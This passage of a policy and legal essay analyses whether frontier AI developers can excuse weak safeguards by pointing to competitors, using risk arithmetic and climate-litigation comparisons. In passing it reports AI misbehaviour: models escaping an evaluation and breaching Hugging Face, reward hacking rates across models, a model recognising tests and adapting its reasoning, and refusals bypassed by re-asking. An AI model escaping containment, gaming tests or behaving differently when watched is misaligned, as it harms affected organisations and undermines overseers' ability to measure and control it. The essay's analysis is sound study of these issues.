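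The same thing happens more slowly if moderate risks continue for years. If the five developers each run a 2% risk of catastrophe a year, their combined risk over ten years is 63.6%. If one of them halves its yearly risk throughout, its own ten-year risk falls by 8.7 percentage points, but the combined risk falls by only 3.9 points, to 59.7%, because the other four have a 55% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. That developer could fairly say that more than half of its effort had been wasted, though it would still have reduced the combined risk substantially.

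These losses arise only because the example assumes that a second catastrophe adds nothing to the first, as with human extinction. Smaller accidents can happen repeatedly, so the expected number adds up across developers. If five developers each have a 2% annual risk of an accident, the expected total is 0.10 accidents a year. If one of them halves its risk, the total falls by the full amount of that cut, to 0.09.

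An accident of the smaller kind happened in July 2026, when, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI's models evaded the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Competitors' conduct had no bearing on whether OpenAI contained the evaluation. If OpenAI had contained it, no rival would have carried out that breach instead, so the replacement rate was zero.

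The formula holds only if the accidents are independent. Suppose instead that all five developers use the same training method, and there is a 2% chance that it has a hidden flaw which makes every system trained with it go wrong. The total risk is then 2%, and it stays at 2% if one developer gives up the method, because the other four systems are still enough to cause the catastrophe. The same problem arises when two fires merge before they reach a house and either would have been enough to destroy it.

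Some evidence suggests that models from different developers share weaknesses. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the safety company Gray Swan, which measured, among other things, how often models engage in reward hacking, meaning that they exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. Models from several leading developers did this, which suggests a shared cause. But the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which suggests that a developer can do a lot to reduce its own rate without waiting for the others.

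Sharing methods can also make one developer's safety work more effective. If it finds a safeguard that halves each developer's risk and the other four adopt it, the total risk in the first example falls from 9.6% to 4.9%, about five times the reduction from one developer using it alone. The German Constitutional Court thought clean technology might spread in a similar way.

### Misuse, where one unprotected model is enough

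An attacker who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will provide it. If four developers guard their models well and a fifth does not, the attacker uses the fifth. The danger then depends on the most capable unprotected model, and better safeguards on the other four do not reduce it.

Unprotected models are easy to find because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download, run and alter such an open-weight model. A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor users, ban them and repair its safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The safeguards that remain are often weak. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro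 refused some of the institute's tasks, the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that another open-weight model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, helped British and American government testers with offensive cyber operations without resistance.

However, open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, so a safeguard on a leading closed model keeps its dangerous abilities from attackers until an open-weight model catches up. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests of general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another index and counts the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.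 On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day for each day without a better open release.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones in cyberattacks. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On tasks that test single skills, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, so the gap may have stopped narrowing, although the two institutes use different tests.

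These figures could be wrong in either direction. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But AISI did not try as hard as a determined attacker would to get the most out of the open-weight models, which may make the gap look larger than it is. AISI also warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

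The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose a new model can find weaknesses in the networks of hospitals and power companies, and defenders need ten months to repair them. As long as the weaknesses exist and attackers have the model, there is a 1% chance each month of a catastrophic attack.

| What happens | Months in which attackers have the model and the weaknesses remain | Risk of catastrophe |
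|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the model unprotected | 10 | 9.6% |
| It protects the model, defenders start repairs at once, an unprotected equivalent appears after 4 months | 6 | 5.9% |
| The same, but the equivalent appears after 7 months | 3 | 3.0% |
| It protects the model, but defenders start repairs only when the equivalent appears | 10 | 9.6%, but later |

In the last case the safeguard delays the danger without reducing it. A developer can avoid that outcome by giving defenders early access to the protected model, so it partly controls how useful the delay is.

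The evidence on whether defenders can use the time is mixed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open releases, as saying that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Security fixes can even help attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned public fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each before users had received the fixes. But defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July breach.

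For a safeguard against misuse, the replacement rate is therefore near zero for some months and then rises towards one. In the oil market it can instead fall, from full replacement over months to partial replacement over decades. A judge who asked only whether attackers would eventually get the same help elsewhere would overlook the months when they could not get it.

The argument also works differently for developers that publish their weights. When Amazon released its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, it was 175 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been available for almost a month and scored higher, at 337 to Ergo's 323. Amazon could argue with some justification that Ergo gave attackers little they did not already have, as far as a general index can show that. Moonshot could not make that argument about Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it raised the top score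 on that index among models anyone could download.

DeepSeek makes this comparison in its own rules. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that in each area of risk the company applies stricter conditions to publishing a model that matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model already available. The comparison makes sense for one release at a time, but it fails when two developers are each about to publish an equally dangerous model. Each can truthfully say that its own restraint would change nothing because the other will publish, although together they could delay the danger by months. The physical argument fails against both, and a judge would have to rely on partial responsibility instead.

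### Racing, where the work goes to a rival

A developer can also claim that its withdrawal would make matters worse. Someone else would do the work, and do it less carefully. Let L be the replacement rate and k the risk of the rival's work relative to the developer's own, so that k = 2 means that the rival is twice as dangerous for the same work. The effect of withdrawal follows in three steps:

1. The developer stops, which removes its own risk. Count that risk as 1.
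2. Rivals take over a fraction L of the work at k times the risk, which adds L × k.
3. The total therefore falls by 1 − Lk, as a fraction of the risk the developer used to run.

At L = 0.6 and k = 2 the result is −0.2, so withdrawal raises the total risk by a fifth of the developer's former risk. If one of five developers at 2% each withdraws, it removes 2 percentage points of risk and its four rivals add 2.4 between them. Each rival now has a risk of 2.6%, and the total rises from 9.6% to 10.0%. The table shows other combinations of L and k, with negative numbers where withdrawal increases the total risk.

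| Replacement rate L | Rival half as risky (k = 0.5) | Equally risky (k = 1) | Twice as risky (k = 2) | Five times as risky (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −3.50 |

Withdrawal does harm whenever k, how many times more harmful the replacement is per unit, is greater than 1/L, where L is the share of withdrawn output that competitors replace. This rarely happens with oil, because a barrel releases about the same CO2 whoever pumps it. AI developers can differ much more in the risk they create, so their substitution argument is potentially stronger than Shell's.

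The replacement rate may be high as well, because a developer that stops work normally frees its computer chips for somebody else. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a competitor, when chips were scarce and rental prices had risen by about 30%. If Anthropic withdrew, a rival could rent what it gave up. In this respect a developer resembles Shell's trading arm more than its oil wells. A developer could lower L by keeping its chips and using them for safety research, at considerable expense.

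k is much harder to establish. Gray Swan's results give a rough indication, if reward hacking is at all predictive of more serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases. If their work went to GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8%, k would be 0.2. If it went to xAI's Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9%, k would be about 12. If 70% of the work went to Astra and 30% to Grok, the average would be 3.9, so a minority of customers choosing a careless rival can outweigh a majority choosing a careful one. But a rate of cheating on tests is very different from a probability of catastrophe, and the ranking changes with the test. Google DeepMind's models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they process, but another of its models had the worst rate of reward hacking.

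A judge can still check whether the developers' claims are consistent with each other. If developer A is right that B is twice as dangerous, B cannot also be right, by the same measure, that A is worse. If all five developers plead that their rivals are less careful, the least careful of them must be wrong, and its withdrawal would lower the total risk at any replacement rate. The argument therefore cannot hold for all of them, and each developer would have to prove that it holds in its own case.

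The formula also leaves out how the remaining rivals react. With one fewer competitor, they may feel less pressure and spend longer on testing. If the four rivals in the example then cut their risk by a tenth, from 2.6% to 2.34% each, the total is 9.0%, lower than before the withdrawal. They might equally rush to take the place of the developer that withdrew. A modest change in the rivals' behaviour can outweigh the direct effect of the withdrawal, so a defendant that proves L and k has still not proved that its restraint would do harm.

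Recent events do not settle whether a pause by one developer leads its rivals to slow down or speed up. 刘 reports that OpenAI said on 18 November 2026 that it had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to gain time for safeguards. The two leading American developers held back at about the same time, so a pause by one need not make the other speed up. However, both may have been responding to the same dangers rather than to each other. If developers of open-weight models keep going, a two-month delay also uses up much of a three- or four-month lead over them.

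### Protecting a model without withholding it

The racing argument concerns a developer that gives up work. A developer can also keep the work and do it more safely, for instance by guarding the weights against theft, monitoring users or keeping its experimental systems off the internet. Rivals then take over only the work of customers who leave because of the safeguards.

Suppose a developer's work carries a total risk of 1. A safeguard halves the risk on the work it keeps but drives 5% of its work to a rival that is twice as dangerous as the developer was without the safeguard. The developer's risk falls to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and the rival adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, so the total is 0.575, or 42.5% lower. In this example, the safeguard reduces total risk unless at least a third of the work moves. So even a developer whose withdrawal would increase risk can reduce it by adding safeguards to the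 work it keeps.

Customers do not seem to leave that easily. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. Yet Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Many customers evidently pay far more for reasons other than price, perhaps because they also have harder tasks that the cheaper model cannot do. They would probably tolerate some inconvenience from a safeguard. Those who leave may include the people the safeguard was meant to stop, so their share of the work can understate the risk they take with them. If they intend an attack, the time until an unprotected model can do what they need matters more than the developer's market share.

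### Developers' shares compared with the Netherlands

The small-share argument fits frontier AI developers badly because there are so few of them. The nearest equivalent to a measured share of emissions is compute, the computing capacity that developers use to build and run their models. Epoch AI estimated developers' compute for December 2025 in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100 chip. The last two columns are calculated from those estimates, and the final one also uses Epoch AI's rough figure of 16 million such units in operation worldwide.

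| Developer | Estimated compute (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Share of all AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 10% | 4% |

Even the smallest of the five has a share eight to ten times the Netherlands' share of world emissions, and about ten times RWE's. The estimates are uncertain (Google DeepMind could have anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million units), but no plausible error would bring any of the five down to 0.5%. Courts that refused to excuse the Netherlands would find it even harder to excuse these developers.

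A defendant might point out, however, that the five together use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest goes to systems that recommend posts and advertisements, make pictures or do biological research. A share can look large or small depending on the total that a court chooses, as with American power stations and world emissions. For accidents with the most capable systems, the compute of the developers that build them is the more sensible total. Owners of chips would have different shares again. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, though they rent much of it out.

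The shares are also changing. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry as a whole. In its illustration, two companies that start with a combined 20% of the world's compute reach 40% in two and a half years. If this continued, the small-share argument would weaken each year for the leaders and strengthen for everyone else.

But compute measures the size of a developer's business, not how dangerous it is. A developer with a tenth of the compute and five times the other developers' risk per chip would create 36% of the combined risk. Compute is an even worse guide to misuse risk. Epoch AI's table of models gives Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 a slightly higher score than Grok 4, released half a year earlier, although the estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 took only about a hundredth as much compute to train. The compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but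 even if it is several times too high, a company with a tiny share of the world's chips can determine what attackers can download.

### Units, budgets, thresholds and probabilities

The judges in Urgenda could count emissions in tonnes, but catastrophic AI risk has no equivalent unit. Tests of models are a poor substitute because a model, unlike a power station, may behave differently when it is being measured. Tom's Hardware reports that in one of OpenAI's own tests the rate of misbehaviour fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and that the model sometimes recognised a test and adapted its explanations. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from the model behaving better when it detects a test.

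According to a Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the research company SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. The report also quotes DeepSeek as saying that its self-imposed limits rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is only beginning.

Governments have agreed on a temperature limit, but not on how much total AI risk is acceptable. If they set a ceiling of 1% a year and divided it equally among five developers, each could run a risk of 0.2%, so a developer at 2% would have to cut its risk by 90%. If they divided it by compute instead, OpenAI would get 0.28% and SpaceXAI 0.1%, which would allow the largest developer the most risk. Somebody has to choose both the ceiling and how to divide it, and the German carmakers won partly because no law had made that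 choice for them.

Thresholds are more of a problem for AI than for warming. A model might be useless to someone making a pathogen until it reaches a certain level of ability, and then very useful. Suppose that level is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 on some scale, and the best model so far has reached 150 without crossing it. A developer that trains a model to 155 has a one in ten chance of crossing the threshold, because 5 of the remaining 50 points lie between 150 and 155. A developer that trains a model to 140 has no chance of crossing it, even if it uses as much compute. As with the dyke, a small step can carry a large expected harm, but only if the developer is the first to take it or, for misuse, the first to publish an unprotected model above the threshold. The two large jumps in cyber ability that AISI saw in April 2026 suggest that dangerous abilities do not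 always increase smoothly.

The probabilities are in dispute, which matters more for deciding how much to require of a developer than for deciding whether its precautions reduce the total risk. If accidents are independent, more than nine tenths of any reduction in one developer's risk carries through to the total, whether each of the five developers runs a yearly risk of 2% or 0.002%. But suppose a judge is deciding whether to require a safeguard that halves one developer's risk and costs $1 billion a year, and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. At 2%, the safeguard prevents about $100 billion of expected damage a year. At 0.002%, it prevents about $100 million, a tenth of what it costs.

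## AI developers' clauses on what competitors do, tested against the judgments

Frontier AI developers have written versions of the drop-in-the-ocean defence into their safety policies. These competitor clauses let a developer relax or drop a safeguard because of what its competitors do. Judges don't have to accept such a clause as an excuse, but it shows in advance which argument the developer would make and which facts it would rely on.

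### What the clauses say

Anthropic changed its position most openly. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic could amend the policy, and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments. But while the policy was in force, the commitment did not depend on what rivals did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe it as a commitment to pause.

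Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, explains that the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while the rest carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

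The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to invent a new biological weapon, Anthropic would extend its existing protections to cover more ways of misusing the model. It recommends that the industry do much more, with security so strong that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to steal the model. Anthropic "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own.

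An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- **It is clearly ahead.** If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay if necessary.
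- **One competitor finds a better safeguard.** It will make a significant effort to match a safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but will not necessarily delay.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

OpenAI has a shorter clause in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses for severe risks. When it updated the framework in April 2025, OpenAI said that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other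 developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. When OpenAI published a separate document on its legal obligations in 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, saying that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on theirs. In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta reserved its strictest response, stopping development, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, which excludes a model that gives attackers only what they could get elsewhere.

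By contrast, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, lets a company do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a reference model with acceptable risks. The company must also know the reference model well, so the reference is usually one of its own models. A rival's unsafe model cannot serve as the reference, so the comparison gives a company no reason to match it.

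| Clause | Version of the defence | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic makes no commitment to delay when a careless rival is close behind | Inaction and substitution | Rivals would carry on, and a pause would leave the world less safe |
| OpenAI may adjust its requirements after a rival's unsafe release | Substitution | Attackers can already get the same help from the rival |
| Google DeepMind may adopt some safeguards only if others do | Inaction | The safeguard achieves little on its own |
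| Meta stops development only for a unique danger | Substitution | Attackers have other sources for the same help |

None of these companies says that its share of the risk is too small to matter, a claim that would fit poorly with telling investors that it leads the field. Anthropic comes closest when it promises to admit that a model poses significant risks even if the model's "marginal contribution" to the total is limited. But that promise weakens the small-share argument, because it requires Anthropic to report the danger itself and not only how it compares with the total.

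### The courts' objection to pointing at others

Anthropic's policy allows it to use what it calls a marginal risk analysis to justify going ahead, by arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower in view of the "risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The argument depends heavily on the word "unavoidably". Anthropic cannot avoid the risks that OpenAI creates, but OpenAI can. If each of five developers treats the risks from the other four as fixed, all five can write an accurate analysis that justifies going ahead, although together they could avoid the whole risk. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected the State's argument partly because any country could use it to avoid doing its part, and any developer could use Anthropic's argument in the same way.

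The appendix has a related gap. Suppose five developers are level with each other and all but one are careful. The commitment for a leader does not apply because nobody is clearly ahead, and the commitment to match competitors does not apply because one of them is not careful. Each of the four careful developers could then have this policy and no obligation to delay. A delay would also be most likely to matter in this situation, since a close race puts the most pressure on everyone to cut corners.

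The commitment to match careful rivals also has the same weakness as a country's promise to cut its emissions only after every other country has done so. If all five developers adopt that rule, they will stay careful once they all are, but none of them will go first. A developer could avoid this by committing to act when two or three rivals do, or when developers with most of the industry's computing capacity do, so that one careless company could no longer release all the others from their commitments.

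Anthropic has made commitments that a company wanting only an excuse would be unlikely to make. It undertakes at least to keep its present protections against common chemical and biological weapons. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, and Anthropic (2026) said explicitly in an April update that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. If a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision, the company must publish a comparison with its rivals, explain the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to press for regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

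These procedures make the excuse visible, but the company that benefits from it still decides whether the facts support it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has replaced hard commitments with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable, though he gives it credit for saying so openly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks more generally whether the industry should police itself. In court, by contrast, the Dutch State had to persuade judges with no interest in the result that other countries' conduct excused it.

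### The developer's own part

The Hague judges told Shell that it had to do its part even though others were also responsible. They gave little weight to its complaint about distorted competition because Shell supplied no details. Anthropic accepts the first point by separating its own plans from its recommendations. It concedes that a developer owes something whatever its rivals do, and disputes only how much.

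In Urgenda, the courts settled a similar dispute partly by pointing to a higher target that the State had set itself and later dropped without a scientific reason. Anthropic's record resembles the State's, and a claimant would quote both its former commitment to keep risks acceptable whatever its rivals did and the view it still publishes of what would keep risks low.

The resemblance is incomplete because the Dutch figure came from a scientific scenario that many governments had endorsed, whereas the recommendations are one company's opinion and, as Anthropic says, will probably change. Anthropic also gave a reason for lowering its commitment. To the extent that the reason is simply that others may not act, the Dutch courts rejected it. But Anthropic also makes the stronger claim that a lone pause would leave the world less safe, and the Dutch Supreme Court had no such claim before it. The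 ruling in Shell's favour comes closer to addressing that claim.

### The 2024 objection that an order would achieve nothing

The Hague Court of Appeal tested the order against Shell by comparing the world with the order to the world without it. OpenAI's condition about overall risk requires the same comparison, since the company would have to ask whether relaxing a safeguard would make the world more dangerous.

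A developer's safeguard would sometimes do little once a competitor has released a similar model without one. If a rival publishes the weights of an unprotected model that can help design a pathogen, and 95 of every 100 groups that want such help can find and run it, OpenAI's safeguard on an equally capable model stops only the other five. That is a much smaller benefit than before the release, but letting five more groups get that help may still be too dangerous when the harm is a pandemic.

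If the rival keeps its model on its own servers and repairs the safeguard after a month, an OpenAI model with relaxed safeguards becomes the one that attackers use. OpenAI would therefore have to end the adjustment once the rival repairs its safeguard.

The condition that OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival is weaker than it seems. If the rival blocks 10% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 90%, OpenAI could drop to 20% and still meet the condition. A third developer with the same clause could do the same, so the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. The condition about overall risk would prevent this, provided that OpenAI applies it strictly.

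The Shell reasoning also covers only safeguards against harm that rivals would cause anyway. A rival's reckless release is no reason for OpenAI to supervise its own agents less closely, because if OpenAI prevents an accident with its agents, no rival will cause that accident instead. A clause that lets a developer relax its "requirements" without making this distinction allows more than the reasoning supports.

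Anthropic's claim about the weakest developers is also incomplete, because if the leader pauses, the next fastest developer sets the pace, and that developer may not be the least careful. Karpf wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic was winning the race. A pause then would have helped its closest rivals first. Anthropic would therefore need to show that those companies were more dangerous than itself, and by enough to outweigh the risk it removed by pausing, which its general statement about weak protections does not do.

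The burden of proof could decide a case, as it did for Shell, which did not bear it, and for the mining companies, which did. A developer that relies on its own clause takes on that burden voluntarily. OpenAI promised to confirm "rigorously" that the risks have changed, and Anthropic promised to publish what it knows about its competitors. If a developer relaxed a safeguard and could not produce the analysis it had promised, a judge would have good reason to doubt that the clause was the real explanation.

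### The argument that a careful developer must stay influential

The developers' best reply is that they can do more for safety while they are ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this argument most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes a "Race to the Top" in which a successful and careful company leads others to follow its example. Competitors can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. He also asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this effect is stronger for the leading company, so if a precaution made Anthropic lose its lead, it would also lose some of this influence.

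This is a better argument than the one for plain inaction, because it doesn't treat rivals as beyond the developer's control. Whether it justifies skipping a precaution depends on the numbers. Suppose five developers would each run a 2% yearly risk of a catastrophic accident, and the precaution would halve the leader's risk to 1% but cause it to lose its lead.

| How far the leader's example lowers each rival's risk | Total risk if it keeps the lead and skips the precaution | Total risk if it takes the precaution and loses all influence |
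|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 1.8% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| From 2% to 1.5% | 7.7% | 8.7% |

With the weaker influence, the precaution is worth taking even if the developer never influences anyone again, but with the stronger influence the developer would be right to skip it. The argument can therefore succeed only if the leader's example substantially lowers its rivals' risk and most of that effect disappears when the leader falls behind.

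Amodei weakens the second condition in a footnote, where he says that the Race to the Top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin attributes to Anthropic the remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which fits badly with the footnote. If the footnote is right, a developer that slows down keeps some of its influence, so it has a smaller loss to weigh against the precaution.

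The lead also has a drawback missing from the table, which is that, as Amodei concedes, being ahead "accelerates the field". This is the main objection in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic's example encourages other companies to be safer but also to build superintelligence faster, and he doubts that even Anthropic's own standard of safety is high enough to make that worthwhile.

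Some evidence suggests that precautions reduce a developer's influence less than the argument assumes. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical personal blog, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Yet in September Karpf still described Anthropic as winning. One case proves little, since rivals had problems of their own that year and a longer delay might have ended differently, but it shows that a leader can slow down for several months and stay ahead.

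Judges would probably also ask what the developer will do with its influence, and when. A developer that skips a precaution now in exchange for safety work later is making the kind of offer that failed in Urgenda, where the State promised to catch up after 2020 without saying how. The developer would be more convincing if it could point to specific safeguards that rivals had copied from it, with some evidence that they would not have adopted them anyway.

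### What rivals did in 2026

The German Constitutional Court's argument from trust depends on one party's effort encouraging the others. In the second half of 2026, AI developers provided a small test of whether restraint spreads this way in their industry.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower progress in AI capabilities because AI was beginning to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic took only one of the paper's three steps on its own. It committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who check whether the company keeps to its safety practices. The other two steps need others to take part. One is common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and the other is coordination with authoritarian governments.

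OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly responded that the company would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, but mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

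Altman's pledge, which matched an unconditional commitment by Anthropic, is the best evidence from 2026 that one developer's commitment can lead to another's. The EU, by contrast, never acted on its conditional climate offer of 2010.

But OpenAI matched a commitment that was easy to make, since evaluators don't by themselves slow a company down, whereas a delay lets its rivals gain ground. It is also hard to know how much Anthropic's example contributed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Altman saying that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and OpenAI had its own reason to reassure people after its agents attacked another company. A pledge to admit evaluators is also not the same as working with them, which Anthropic said in November it had begun to do.

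The delays to training are weaker evidence of reciprocity. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, of at least six weeks, on 30 November, twelve days after OpenAI announced its own pause, but Anthropic had made its decision first. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently delayed a training run by more than a month. OpenAI could have read the prospectus, but it gave its own safety standards as the reason for its pause.

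A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal for flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The two companies were discussing different limits. Amodei concluded that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of what a developer can do alone. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. None of this was conditional on a competitor doing the same. In Urgenda, the Court of Appeal used the Dutch government's own,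 more ambitious target for 2030 against it. If a developer pleads that it cannot slow down alone and then does, a claimant could use the slowdown against it in the same way.

The developer would reply that six weeks is about as long as it can wait. According to Mathur, leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic has decided to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, and it wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, as Tech Trenches reports. Its own delay is therefore roughly a fifth of the one it thinks everyone should have, and that ratio is the closest any developer has come to stating its share. A court might take the ratio as a sensible allowance for competition or as an admission that 14 days is too short, and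 a developer that feared the second reading might be less willing to publish such figures.

Restraint can reassure a rival only if the rival can see it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. UA.News adds that smaller research inside the company continued throughout, which makes up for some of the delay. Embedded evaluators could make each developer's effort visible to the others, as the Paris Agreement is meant to do for countries, and Amodei presents them as the step that would let others verify promises about pace. If the evaluators work, OpenAI's pledge, though easy to make, may matter more than either company's delay, because it would make later, more demanding promises more credible.

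Chinese developers present a harder problem. Mathur puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, so international coordination is probably necessary. He still wants American developers to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race. Even then, he thinks they should go as slowly as they can without losing. Like the German court, Lifland treats the need for others to act as a reason to go first. He accepts rivals' conduct as an excuse only after an attempt to win their cooperation has failed, whereas Anthropic's policy from the start makes its most demanding commitments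 depend on what rivals do.

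## What law a court could apply to an AI developer's share of the risk

A judge will examine a developer's competitor clause only after somebody brings a case that the law recognises. Urgenda had five things when it defeated the drop-in-the-ocean defence, and a claimant against an AI developer has a partial version of each.

| What a claimant needs | What Urgenda had | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main gap |
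|---|---|---|---|
| A recognised duty | Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention | Negligence, public nuisance, new AI statutes | No ruling yet on a catastrophic AI risk |
| Agreed facts | IPCC findings that the State accepted | Developers' own warnings and incident reports | Nobody agrees on the probabilities |
| A standard for the amount | A cut of 25–40% | Developers' safety policies, specific precautions | No agreed level of acceptable risk |
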